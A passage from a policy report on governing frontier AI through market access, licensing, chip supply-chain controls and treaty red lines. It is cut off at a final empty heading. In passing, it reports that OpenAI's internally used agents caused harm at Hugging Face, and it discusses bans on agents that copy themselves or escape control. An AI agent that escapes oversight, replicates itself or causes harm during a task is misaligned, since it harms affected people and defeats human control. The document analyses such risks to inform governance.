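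A developer would usually stay in the EU market. Suppose a company has an annual turnover of €30 billion, including €6 billion from the EU. The maximum fine of 3% of turnover would be €900 million, so paying it once would cost far less than giving up a year of European sales. Complying would usually cost even less than the fine.

A developer has more reason to withdraw from Europe if the Commission demands safer training. A company can filter its chatbot's answers for Europeans only, but it would have to pay for training twice to limit safer training to its European model. If it trains only once, the demand adds expense and delay in every market, while withdrawing loses it only the European one. Rules about training and internal testing are therefore the most likely to drive a developer out, but they are also the ones that might prevent a model from escaping. After a withdrawal, the Commission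 could perhaps still fine the company for past conduct, but it would have little influence over what the company did next.

Models with open weights are also difficult to control through the market. A regulator can order the publisher to stop offering the weights in Europe, but cannot recall the copies on other people's computers. The Omnibus makes some allowance for this in its new ban on AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate images. Its recitals suggest that providers who keep control of a system, for instance through a website, could follow up reports of misuse. Under the recitals, open-source release also affects which corrective measures are reasonable.

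Two further limits come from state power. The AI Act excludes systems that companies sell exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds similar exclusions elsewhere. The AI Office's inspectors also cannot enter a data centre in the United States without American consent, whatever powers EU law gives them within the EU.

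### Certifying states instead of companies

If one large market can influence foreign developers, many markets acting together could influence the governments that regulate those developers. Trager and colleagues propose to do this through an International AI Organization. It would certify states' regulation and leave states to regulate companies.

1. States with advanced AI industries regulate developers at home and agree with other states on minimum standards.
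2. A group of them founds the organisation, which turns the standards into requirements for national law.
3. Each state puts the requirements into its own law. In one version it licenses every model trained with more than about 10²⁴ FLOP, every company that trains with large amounts of compute, and every data centre with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. The data centres must turn away unlicensed developers.
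4. The organisation checks whether the state has adopted the rules and can enforce them, much as ICAO audits aviation authorities, and then grants or refuses a certificate.
5. Participating states bar imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states. They can also refuse to export chips and other AI inputs to those states.
6. In the strictest version, a state has to write these trade bans into its own law to be certified at all.

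The last step addresses a common weakness of treaties, which is that each member would rather leave the burden of punishing a violator to others. If enforcement is a condition of certification, a government that wants to spare a friendly state has to persuade the others to change the rules. Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 study which found that international treaties with trade provisions were much more likely to achieve their aims. States that can't afford a regulator could ask the organisation to monitor companies for them, but they would still impose any penalties themselves.

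A state that hosts a leading developer would benefit in several ways. Its own regulator would inspect its companies, so foreign inspectors would not see the companies' secrets. It would gain protection from careless developers elsewhere. It might also get a reserved seat on the governing board, as the ten most advanced nuclear states do at the IAEA. Some secrets could still leak, however, because people who write standards for frontier models need to know something about how developers train them, and rival states could use the organisation to find out.

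The threat of exclusion is less persuasive because its force depends on who has already joined. The United States would lose a lot by staying out if most large markets took part, but little if only a few small ones did, and those few would lose access to the leading American models. Every government therefore has a reason to wait for the others. Trager and colleagues accept that a small group may have to start, and that under the strictest version, the departure of one key state could set off a cascade that weakens the system or makes it collapse.

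The import ban may also be too broad to be credible. Read literally, it would cover a car if the manufacturer had used an uncertified state's model to write the braking software. The EU and Japan seem very unlikely to turn away such cars because the organisation had refused to certify the United States. A ban limited to AI services would be easier to carry out but would exert less pressure.

Jurisdictional certification therefore looks better suited to stopping new developers from settling in countries with lax rules than to constraining the United States or China. Stopping this regulatory arbitrage would still be useful, since it is one of the main reasons for countries to act together. But certification would probably need at least one of the two powers to join early, because access to their models and chips is much of what membership would offer.

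### Belfield's route from national approval to an international agency

Belfield also starts with national regulation, but his international agency would look at companies and data centres as well as governments. Developers would first have to notify their national government of any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP. Later they would also have to submit a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, as operators of nuclear plants do. Eventually regulators could refuse permission for the run. They could also block the release of a finished model until it passed independent tests, or require more tests and safeguards.

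Belfield expects regulation to concern five to ten very large companies, each capable of a frontier training run only once or twice a year, so there would be 5 to 20 training approvals a year. The plan of Trager and colleagues sets its threshold at 10²⁴ FLOP, which would cover many more training runs. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, 20 times that threshold and a fifth of Belfield's. Both plans would adjust their thresholds over time. Under either plan, release decisions would be more frequent than training decisions, since developers often update a model after training it.

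Belfield's International AI Agency would harmonise these national regimes, check compliance and help states share the benefits of AI. He places monitoring governments and monitoring projects on a spectrum. The difference matters most for safety when a competent regulator makes a single bad decision. An agency with access to the project might notice the mistake, while ICAO-style auditors would not. To provide that access, the host state would have to let outsiders much closer to its leading models.

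The two plans also use different kinds of pressure. Trager and colleagues rely mainly on access to markets. Belfield relies mainly on access to advanced chips, which gives his agency little leverage over the United States. He thinks the United States and its allies would most likely join without China, because of general antagonism, Chinese objections to American export controls and fears of espionage. Such an agency could set common rules for most frontier developers but could not reassure its members about Chinese developers.

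The plan relied on some conditions that no longer hold. When Belfield wrote, an American executive order required developers to report large training runs, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Belfield also expected the network of AI safety institutes to grow into the agency, but the network now concentrates on the science of measurement. He did acknowledge that building these institutions might take decades.

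### Federal law in the United States

The US federal government has no power to approve models, though such a power would cover more frontier developers than any other country's could. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing regime under an independent oversight body in 2023, according to *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation* (2023), but the executive order of June 2026 disclaimed any licensing regime. Several American states require developers to report serious incidents, but this requirement does not give them the power to approve models.

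The Senate draft that Stan described, still under negotiation in September 2026, would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. OpenAI also wants federal law to replace state laws on the same risks, but its proposal would require testing without giving regulators the power to block a model. If Congress adopted OpenAI's approach, states would lose their own frontier safety rules and no American regulator would gain the power to stop a release.

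Much of the dispute is over who bears the burden of proof. Under a licensing regime the developer must satisfy the regulator, so unclear evidence delays the release. If the government instead has a power to block releases, it must show that the model is unsafe, and the release goes ahead when the evidence is unclear. In OpenAI's scheme the developer decides either way. Unclear evidence is likely to be common, given how much scores varied when competent institutes tested the same model, so the burden of proof could affect more releases than the choice of tests.

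A serious drawback of licensing is that large companies can wait for a regulator more easily than new ones can. OpenAI warns against rules that lock today's industry structure into law, though such rules would protect OpenAI itself. Giving regulators the power to block models burdens companies less, but regulators can act too late, especially if the developer has already published the weights.

OpenAI also proposes that federal agencies stop using frontier systems that have not gone through a recognised safety evaluation. The government would then use its purchasing power to influence developers, much as the EU uses access to its market. This would put pressure on companies that want government contracts, but not on a developer that keeps its best model for its own research. Foreign governments would have no formal say over a release under OpenAI's scheme, but they could read the published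 findings before deciding whether to allow the model in their own markets.

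## Overseeing computing power through the chip supply chain

A developer that ignores a licensing rule still needs thousands of specialised chips to train a frontier model, and only a few companies can make them. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argued that governments should base much of their oversight on this dependence. Many later proposals build on that paper, including those by Belfield, a co-author.

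The paper rates the inputs to AI on four properties, and compute scores high on all of them. Officials can detect it, because a large training run needs thousands of chips drawing a lot of power. Sellers can exclude a buyer by refusing to ship chips, whereas it is much harder to withhold an algorithm that anyone can copy. Compute is also easy to measure, and its supply chain is concentrated. Data, algorithms and skilled people do not score high on any of the four properties. These ratings are judgements, but compute does seem to be the only input that customs officers could count.

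Sastry and colleagues also explain why governments should not wait until a model is finished to act. Copies can run on relatively little hardware, so nobody can reliably find them all, and thieves or hostile states will ignore rules about use. The paper warned in 2024 that even a model used only internally by its developer could do harm, as OpenAI's agents later did at Hugging Face.

### From lithography machine to data centre

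Advanced chips depend on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use light of a very short wavelength to print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes them. A fabrication plant prints, etches and coats each wafer in hundreds of steps to produce processors. Each processor needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep it busy. Packaging then joins the processor and the memory on one base. The company that designed the chip, most often Nvidia, sells it to the firms that build and run data centres.

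| Stage | Leading firms | States | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML | Netherlands | One maker |
| Fabrication | TSMC, Samsung | Taiwan, South Korea | TSMC had about 90% of contract manufacturing of advanced chips in 2020 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | Three firms make nearly all of it |
| Packaging | TSMC | Taiwan | TSMC does most of it for AI chips |
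| Design | Nvidia, AMD, Google | United States | Nvidia had over 90% of data-centre graphics processors by about 2023 |
| Data centres | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | United States | The United States has about 75% of the power of the largest AI supercomputers, China about 15% |

The percentages for fabrication and design come from Sastry and colleagues and are several years old. Nvidia's figure probably overstates its position in AI chips today, because Google and Amazon now fill many of their own data centres with chips they designed. National shares have changed less. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, put the combined American and Chinese share of the computing power behind frontier systems at about 90%.

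Making a chip requires every stage of the supply chain, so the suppliers at any one stage can cut a country off if they all refuse to sell to it. If only some refuse, the country can buy from the others. The Netherlands alone can deny a country new EUV machines, while cutting off high-bandwidth memory requires both South Korea and the United States to act. Fabrication and EUV lithography are the strongest chokepoints. Packaging is a weaker one because other firms can add capacity more easily.

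This is the basis for the claim that a few states can oversee compute without a universal treaty. Together, the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea, the United States and Japan (whose firms make many of the chemicals and tools that chip plants use) could set conditions for almost any buyer of frontier-grade chips. But refusing to sell new machines does not stop the ones already installed, and a supplier club, like Belfield's agency, would have little leverage over the United States, where most of the chips are. The claim is therefore stronger for keeping chips out of a country than for supervising developers that already have them.

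### How many chips a frontier run needs

The number of chips in a training run depends on the total amount of computation, the length of the run and the useful speed of each chip:

chips = total FLOP ÷ (seconds × useful FLOP per second per chip).

A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the level that Belfield's plan uses, might take 90 days. A chip that delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second does about 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP in that time, so the run needs about 32,000 chips. That speed is roughly 40% of the theoretical peak of Nvidia's H100, a chip announced in 2022. It is below the peak because chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data from each other.

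| Useful FLOP per second per chip | 90 days | 180 days | 365 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10¹⁴ | 32,150 | 16,075 | 7,930 |
| 10¹⁵ | 12,860 | 6,430 | 3,170 |
| 4 × 10¹⁵ | 3,215 | 1,610 | 790 |

Using chips 2.5 times as fast cuts the number needed to about 13,000, so rules based on chip counts also have to account for chip speed. Doubling the length of the training run halves that number. A developer in a race has little reason to wait a year for a model that may be out of date by then, but one that wants to stay unnoticed might accept the delay.

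A data centre with 32,000 chips is hard to hide. If each chip, with its share of the servers and cooling, draws 1.5 kilowatts, the site needs about 48 megawatts, as much as tens of thousands of homes. The chips also need fast connections to each other and have to come from a handful of suppliers. Satellite images are of limited help, because most large data centres hold ordinary servers and look much like AI sites from above. Sastry and colleagues note that a determined state could put a data centre underground, though probably at a much higher cost. Officials would learn more by comparing images with power contracts and chip sales.

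Frontier training runs may also grow faster than chips improve. In 2024, Belfield thought a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be possible by 2030, using tens of millions of H100-equivalents and 5 gigawatts of power. Very few companies or states could afford such a run, and it would be easy to notice.

### American export controls

The United States can control many chips that never enter the country. Under its foreign direct product rule, a chip made abroad with certain American technology or software needs an American licence, much as a chip made in the United States would. Advanced chip plants everywhere use American tools, so the rule covers most of the AI chips TSMC makes. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues the licences.

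American policy has changed direction several times since the first broad controls on AI chips in October 2022. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have set up worldwide licensing tiers, but four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips bound for China. Its conditions mostly protect American supply. For example, shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the volume shipped for use in the United States. The requirement that buyers screen their remote users would also suit a safety regime.

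Since November 2023, companies based in China have needed a licence even for chips they install abroad, according to Greenberg Traurig. BIS (2026) reminded exporters of this requirement in May. However, Chinese developers could still rent chips that somebody else owned. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 mostly closes this gap. Exporters now need a licence if they know that chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another country under an American arms embargo (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

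"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. At the useful speed in the calculation above, that many chips would take more than ten years to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. The threshold is far lower than an overseer would need to catch frontier training, which makes sense if the aim is to keep Chinese companies' total access low.

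The rule also counts linked data centres together, so splitting a customer's work between connected sites does not avoid it. It covers later changes of use, even by an owner who had no part in the original sale. Exporters also need licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS sees a risk of diversion, unless the user has an American parent company. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) says data centres that already exceed the threshold for Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. It also reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule.

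### What the other suppliers do

The United States needs its partners most for chipmaking equipment. The Dutch government has kept ASML's EUV machines out of China since 2019, and since 2023 it has also required export licences for the more advanced of the company's previous-generation machines. Japan has required export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment since July 2023. Taiwan added Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, and SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, to its export control list in June 2025. South Korea's memory makers are subject to American rules that have restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China since December 2024, even when the memory is made in South Korea.

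These governments' goals differ. ASML loses sales whenever the list grows, and *US Secures Netherlands for Pax Silica Alliance in key win* (Martindale, 2026) reported continuing tension over restrictions in the US MATCH Act.

China also controls chokepoints in the supply chain. It dominates the refining of gallium, germanium and several rare earths that the chip industry needs, and has restricted exports of all of them. In October 2025 it announced licence requirements for foreign goods containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths, similar to the American foreign direct product rule. The two governments agreed a truce at the end of that month. In November China suspended the new requirements for a year, and the United States suspended until 9 November 2026 a rule that extended its controls to affiliates of listed companies (Federal Register, 2025). Both sides were using chip controls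 to bargain for economic concessions, and a safety rule that could be dropped in a tariff negotiation would not provide lasting reassurance.

### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is the closest thing to a club of chip suppliers. Its founding declaration, reproduced in NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*, opens with mutual prosperity, technological progress and economic security. The EU, the Netherlands, Germany and Greece joined in June 2026 (Evertiq, *EU ansluter sig till Pax Silica för AI och halvledare*, 2026). Taiwan attended that month's summit but did not sign (TechNews, *台出席矽盛世峰會，美國務院：台灣是 AI 革命要角*, 2026).

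In November 2026 ten members went further and signed the San Francisco Declaration, which treats protecting the supply chain as a shared endeavour, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). Combs's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026) lists the signatories as the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom, and describes an effort to combat the unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) reports that the declaration creates five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions.

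The Netherlands and Taiwan, which hold the two tightest chokepoints, are not on that list. The signatories could still help prevent chip diversion, because several of them are trading hubs or are building large data centres. But trust among them is still limited. Within days of Singapore's signature, the new American rule listed it as one of the five countries where chips might be diverted.

As its American sponsors describe it, Pax Silica also has little to do with AI safety. At the June summit, US Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg said governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", according to Prokerala's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). Deputy Secretary Christopher Landau dismissed global AI governance at the UN as a myth. The group already includes most of the states needed for joint compute oversight and could become the basis for it, but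 the United States, its leading member, would first have to support that.

### Customer checks, registries, location checks and reporting

Export controls decide who gets chips. Other instruments are meant to show who is using them and for what.

Cloud providers can check their customers much as banks do. A provider establishes who a customer is and who owns it, then reports unusually large computing jobs to a regulator. Sastry and colleagues argue that governments need these checks because most AI development runs on rented chips, so regulators usually can't tell who is training models in a data centre from who owns it. The checks also help after an incident, because if investigators can trace an agent to a provider, the provider can shut it down and identify the customer. A state can require such checks only from data centres on its own territory. The American rule of November 2026 partly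 overcomes this limit by requiring foreign data centres that want Nvidia chips to know their large customers' parent companies.

In a chip registry, each advanced chip has a unique number, and sellers record every change of ownership. Belfield would start with the registry and then add random audits, which can be small. If 5% of the chips registered at a site are missing, an inspector who checks 60 numbers at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip, since 1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95. If only 1% are missing, the inspector needs about 300 checks for the same chance. The United States could start a registry alone, because American companies design most of the chips, but it would need other governments' consent to inspect sites abroad.

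Location checks would replace some of those visits. A server in a known place sends a chip a coded question, and the chip signs its answer with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the answer arrives within 10 milliseconds of the question being sent, the chip must be no more than about 1,000 kilometres away. This can distinguish Singapore from Shanghai, but not one side of a border from the other. The method also depends on the key staying secret. Belfield describes a related check on how chips are used, in which an auditor sends challenges to random chips. A late answer suggests that the chip may be busy with an undeclared run, and the auditor learns nothing else about the work.

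Reporting thresholds are the simplest instrument. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, and its developer must notify the Commission. California's law on frontier developers sets its threshold at 10²⁶. The US no longer has a federal equivalent.

| Instrument | What one state can do | What needs partners |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | The United States can license most AI chips worldwide; the Netherlands can withhold EUV machines | Controls on other equipment and on memory; stopping resale |
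| Customer checks | Any state can bind data centres on its territory | Reaching customers who rent elsewhere |
| Chip registry | The United States can require one of its chip designers | Tracking resale and inspecting sites abroad |
| Location checks | The designer's home state can require the feature | Reference servers near foreign sites; follow-up visits |
| Reporting thresholds | A host state can bind its own developers | Adding up runs split between countries |

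Sastry and colleagues also discuss stronger measures built into the hardware. Designers could cap the size of a cluster by limiting how many chips can connect to each other, or prevent a large run from starting until several parties had approved it. The co-authors disagree about which of these measures would be desirable, and some still need basic research. Whoever controlled such a mechanism would have great power over other countries' economies. Sastry and colleagues recommend exempting small-scale computing from any controls and regularly reviewing the list of controlled hardware.

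Chip records could also help states check each other's compliance with a future treaty. Unlike export controls, this would require the cooperation of the state being inspected.

### How much gets through

More than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips has reached China, according to SemiAnalysis figures cited by AIAIAI.FYI. At 1.5 kilowatts each, that is about a million chips. An older estimate from the Center for a New American Security put the number of chips smuggled in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of 140,000. Both figures are uncertain because smuggling leaves few reliable records.

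Despite this leakage, the controls could preserve an American lead, yet fail as a system of safety oversight. A government can stay ahead of a rival despite some smuggling if the rival still has much less compute. But the same leakage is a problem for a government that wants to know about every frontier training run, because a single run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need only about 3% of those million chips. The smuggled chips are probably scattered among many buyers, which makes a secret run harder.

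China's own production raises the same problem. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, far fewer than Nvidia. Yet if each did half the useful work of an H100, that many chips could support three 90-day runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at once. Sastry and colleagues mention the argument that a country could make high-end chips without EUV machines, though much less efficiently, and SMIC already makes fairly advanced chips this way. Memory could also become less of a bottleneck. The Chinese memory maker CXMT reported sharply higher revenue and laid out growth plans for 2027, according to DIGITIMES's *Weekly news roundup* (2026), though ordinary memory is much easier to make than high-bandwidth memory.

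More efficient training also weakens the controls. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported training its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the first American rules. Ho and colleagues estimate that computing cost falls tenfold every two years. If the number of chips needed fell at the same rate, 32,000 would become 3,200 after two years and 320 after four. By then a developer could match today's frontier models in an ordinary server room. The newest models would still need enormous clusters, so compute oversight can probably track the leading developers but will lose track of those a few years behind. Belfield accepts that his proposals would be much less compelling if algorithms improved significantly or if developers could easily spread training over many sites. Compute oversight could also miss specialised models, some of which may be dangerous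 without ever needing much compute.

Training thresholds also don't count the compute used to run models, which matters more now that agents work for hours on one task. A model that uses 10¹¹ of its parameters for each token needs roughly 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. Suppose chips run it at a tenth of their useful training speed. The 32,000 chips from the training run could then produce about 6.4 million tokens a second, enough for about 128,000 agents at 50 tokens a second each. The 760 H100s at the American threshold, which would need a decade to train the model, could run about 3,000 agents.

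Whatever its motives, the American approach of regulating access to hardware has an advantage over a rule about training FLOP, because it covers running models as well as training them. The two can also happen in different countries. SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese developers may train at home and run their models abroad, in which case a foreign host state would see the agents running but not the training.

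### National advantage and shared safety

American export controls restrict buyers mainly by nationality, not by how carefully they develop AI. A data centre that wants to rent 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company with excellent safeguards needs a licence for the chips, while an American company with poor safeguards can buy as many as it can afford. BIS (2026) presented the November rule as a way to stop customers getting round limits on sensitive American technology, and Morrison Foerster describes the controls as part of a military and economic struggle with China. The controls give a Chinese developer no reason to be more careful, because care would not get it more chips.

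Critics think this damages the trust that shared oversight would need. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) calls the declaration's signatories an "exclusive small circle" and argues that a few countries cannot define AI governance for everyone. The newspaper belongs to China's science ministry and has an obvious interest in making this argument. Even so, a Chinese official has good grounds to suspect a chip registry or location check from the same governments, because a device that confirms a chip's declared location also shows the US government where the chip is. Controls also push China to build a supply chain that no foreign government can cut off. Friendly states also worry about being cut off, especially since June 2026, when an American licence order led Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide.

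Supporters answer that there is no other source of leverage. Voluntary promises can lapse, the UN cannot compel anyone, and a government that hosts developers has little reason to accept inspectors unless it gets something in return, which could be access to chips. The United States has already made a few bargains of this sort. A programme that began in October 2024 offered approved foreign data centres easier shipments if they met strict standards for physical security and cybersecurity, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Similar programmes could include safety conditions, which is roughly what Belfield proposes.

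The critics' fear about trust is plausible, but the record so far is mixed. The United States and China reached their narrow deal on AI incidents in 2026 while the controls were in force, so the controls do not rule out all cooperation. However, compute oversight would require each side to reveal its hardware, which that deal did not.

The disagreement therefore depends on whether the United States would relax the controls in exchange for oversight. If China could get chips by accepting inspections and reporting, the controls would give it a reason to accept them, and it would matter less that the controls began in rivalry. If China couldn't get the chips whatever it did, it would have strong reason to refuse inspections and keep building its own, and the controls would give the United States less leverage each year. No American administration has offered China chips in exchange for safety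 oversight, probably because that would give up some of the lead the controls are meant to protect.

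## Setting and enforcing red lines

Licensing and chip controls let a regulator use its judgement to allow one training run and refuse another. A red line allows no such discretion, so governments must decide in advance which act is prohibited and how to detect it.

### The parts of a red line

A workable red line has four parts. The table takes a ban on AI help with biological weapons as its example.

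| Part | Example | Common or national |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited act | Nobody may release a model that gives substantial help to people making a biological weapon | Common |
| Measurable threshold | In a supervised trial with harmless microbes, novices with the model complete key laboratory steps much more often than novices without it | Common minimum; a state may be stricter |
| National law | A developer that releases such a model faces fines, and its managers may face prison | National |
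| Check on the state | Outsiders confirm that the government has the law, requires the trial and acts on the result | Common |

The trial adapts a suggestion by the researcher Luca Righetti, which Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) discuss in *International Agreements on AI Safety*. Righetti wants tests whose results would clearly justify stopping development. A model that answers biology questions well may still be no use to an amateur in a laboratory.

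States need a common minimum threshold because developers could otherwise release a model from the state with the laxest one. Penalties can differ between states, provided they outweigh what a developer gains by breaking the rule. States also need a common system for checking each state's compliance, because few governments will open their records to foreigners unless their rivals do the same.

### When one refusal defeats the purpose

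A ban on AI help with biological weapons would largely fail if a state with a capable developer stayed out and that developer published its model's weights, because anyone abroad could download them. A state without such a developer would do much less damage by staying out. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, doubts that an agreement is realistic. He also argues that these weapons are easy to make but hard to use, since they may infect the attacker, and that AI does not change this. That risk is more likely to deter an army than a small group that does not care whom it infects.

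An agent that copies itself without permission can spread to servers in any country, so one careless host state could defeat a ban on self-replication. Governments are less likely to refuse the ban outright, because none gains from an agent it cannot stop. Wording the ban is the harder problem. One version covers systems "capable of" replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorisation. An agent that can rent a server and copy files arguably has that capability already, so the ban might cover products now on sale. A ban on the act alone would be clearer, but it would apply only after an escape.

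Keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions is useful even if some states refuse. If AI created the same small risk of a mistaken launch in each of nine nuclear-armed states, eight of them could remove about eight-ninths of the total risk by complying. This red line requires little regulation of companies, since governments control the weapons. The American and Chinese leaders agreed in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but neither country can easily check whether the other complies, because the evidence is in some of their most secret software.

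Stopping development at a capability threshold is the most fragile of the four. A state that stops may give up a military and economic advantage to one that continues. Refusal by the United States or China would defeat the purpose, though if the refusing state were several years behind, the others would have some time to persuade it.

### The Global Call and its deadline

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on clear and verifiable red lines with robust enforcement. Two civil society groups, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, manage the campaign. More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award and 11 former heads of state and ministers. The signatories also include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub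 Pachocki, Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton, and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao.

The organisers suggested that states endorse a first set of red lines at the AI summit in India in February 2026 and that the UN Global Dialogue refine them in Geneva in July. By the end of the year, the General Assembly could invite negotiations, or willing ministers could launch them. By early December, no agreement on red lines existed. The Geneva meeting had produced a co-chairs' summary with no prohibitions in it.

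The campaign has had more success with diplomats than with their governments. It held six workshops in six months and engaged diplomats from more than twenty countries. Six dangers came up at every workshop: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, hacking, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and harm to children. But the organisers list possible red lines without endorsing any. This probably made it easier to collect signatures, and it left governments to do the hardest drafting.

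Governments have made the most progress on bans that don't require them to give up a strategic advantage. The G7 countries committed at their 2026 summit to coordinated measures against AI-generated child sexual abuse material, according to Tanner and colleagues. Governments have mostly discussed weapons and loss of control without making commitments. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed guardrails on AI when they met in 2026. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the UN Security Council that countries should start with narrow agreements they can all support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). He also proposed ways for states to verify each other's commitments.

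### What two weapons treaties achieved

Without inspectors, a state can secretly violate an international prohibition for years. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids its members to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons and requires them to ban these weapons at home, but it has no inspectorate. The Soviet Union joined and then ran a huge secret weapons programme, which President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged only in 1992.

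Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent years negotiating a system of checks. The talks collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft, as Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* recounts. An article in War on the Rocks attributes the failure partly to disputes over commercial secrets, defensive research and export controls. The technology made those disputes worse, because the same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or a biological agent, and inspectors may see valuable processes unrelated to weapons.

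The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has all four parts of a red line. It bans the weapons and lists chemicals in schedules, which determine what members must declare and what inspectors may visit. Each member must pass criminal laws and name a national authority to collect declarations from companies and deal with the inspectors. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has about 100 international civil servants to check the declarations, according to AMC Insights (2026), so national governments do most of the daily work.

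The OPCW has overseen the destruction of every declared chemical weapons stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes. It has been less able to stop a member that cheats. Syria joined in 2013, and OPCW investigators later found that its air force had dropped sarin and chlorine on a town in 2017. Other members didn't suspend Syria's voting rights until 2021. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member that suspects another can demand an inspection at short notice, but no member did so in the convention's first 25 years. Many members were also slow to pass the laws the convention requires.

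The chemical weapons treaty has a better record than the biological one, partly because of its design and partly because stockpiles of nerve agent are easier to find and count than a few vials of bacteria. Frontier AI is harder to inspect than chemical weapons but easier than biological ones. A data centre with tens of thousands of chips is easy to spot, but its chips can run a bank's software or train a prohibited model. The chemical treaty is therefore the better template for rules on large training runs, while a ban on certain uses of a finished model would be about as hard to enforce through inspections as a ban on biological weapons.

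### Treaties that stop development at a threshold

Many proposals would set a red line based on training compute, but they disagree widely about where to put it. Scholefield and colleagues reviewed plans for international agreements whose lowest thresholds range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference. Some plans add a higher threshold above which only a joint international laboratory may train models. One plan would ban all training above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, slightly more than the amount used to train GPT-4.

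Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty, in which crossing the compute threshold triggers scrutiny rather than a ban.

1. AI safety institutes set the threshold, decide how to calculate it and revise it.
2. During development, the institutes or other public bodies test each model above the threshold, with access to at least some of its internal workings.
3. Accredited private firms may audit the developer's security and management.
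4. If the institutes find an unacceptable risk, the state concerned has to make sure that development pauses.

The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models, and Scholefield and colleagues think it needs both the United States and China to be effective. It would give the institutes far more authority than their present network has. It also depends on tests that are not yet adequate for this role. Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK institute's view that evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. The treaty therefore requires developers to convince the institutes that their systems are safe, and the institutes may demand a safety case. The IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, from a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, also puts the burden of proof on developers. If tests remain inconclusive, an institute could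 pause almost everything or almost nothing depending on how strict it is, so states would also need a common standard of proof.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe, wants an outright ban. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a draft treaty that starts with the United States and China. The treaty would prohibit training above 10²⁴ FLOP and require reports and monitoring above 10²². Roughly 30 models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025, so the treaty would bar developers from repeating work that was routine when MIRI drafted it.

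The draft also requires owners of more than 16 H100-equivalent chips, worth about $500,000, to move them to monitored sites. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second each, 16 chips would take about 18 days to reach the monitoring threshold and nearly five years to reach the banned level. Somebody with a small unregistered cluster could quickly break the reporting rule but would struggle to train a prohibited model, which makes the limit look less arbitrary. But inspectors would have to oversee clusters the size of a well-funded university laboratory's, not only those of a few giant companies.

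### Whether restraint is rational

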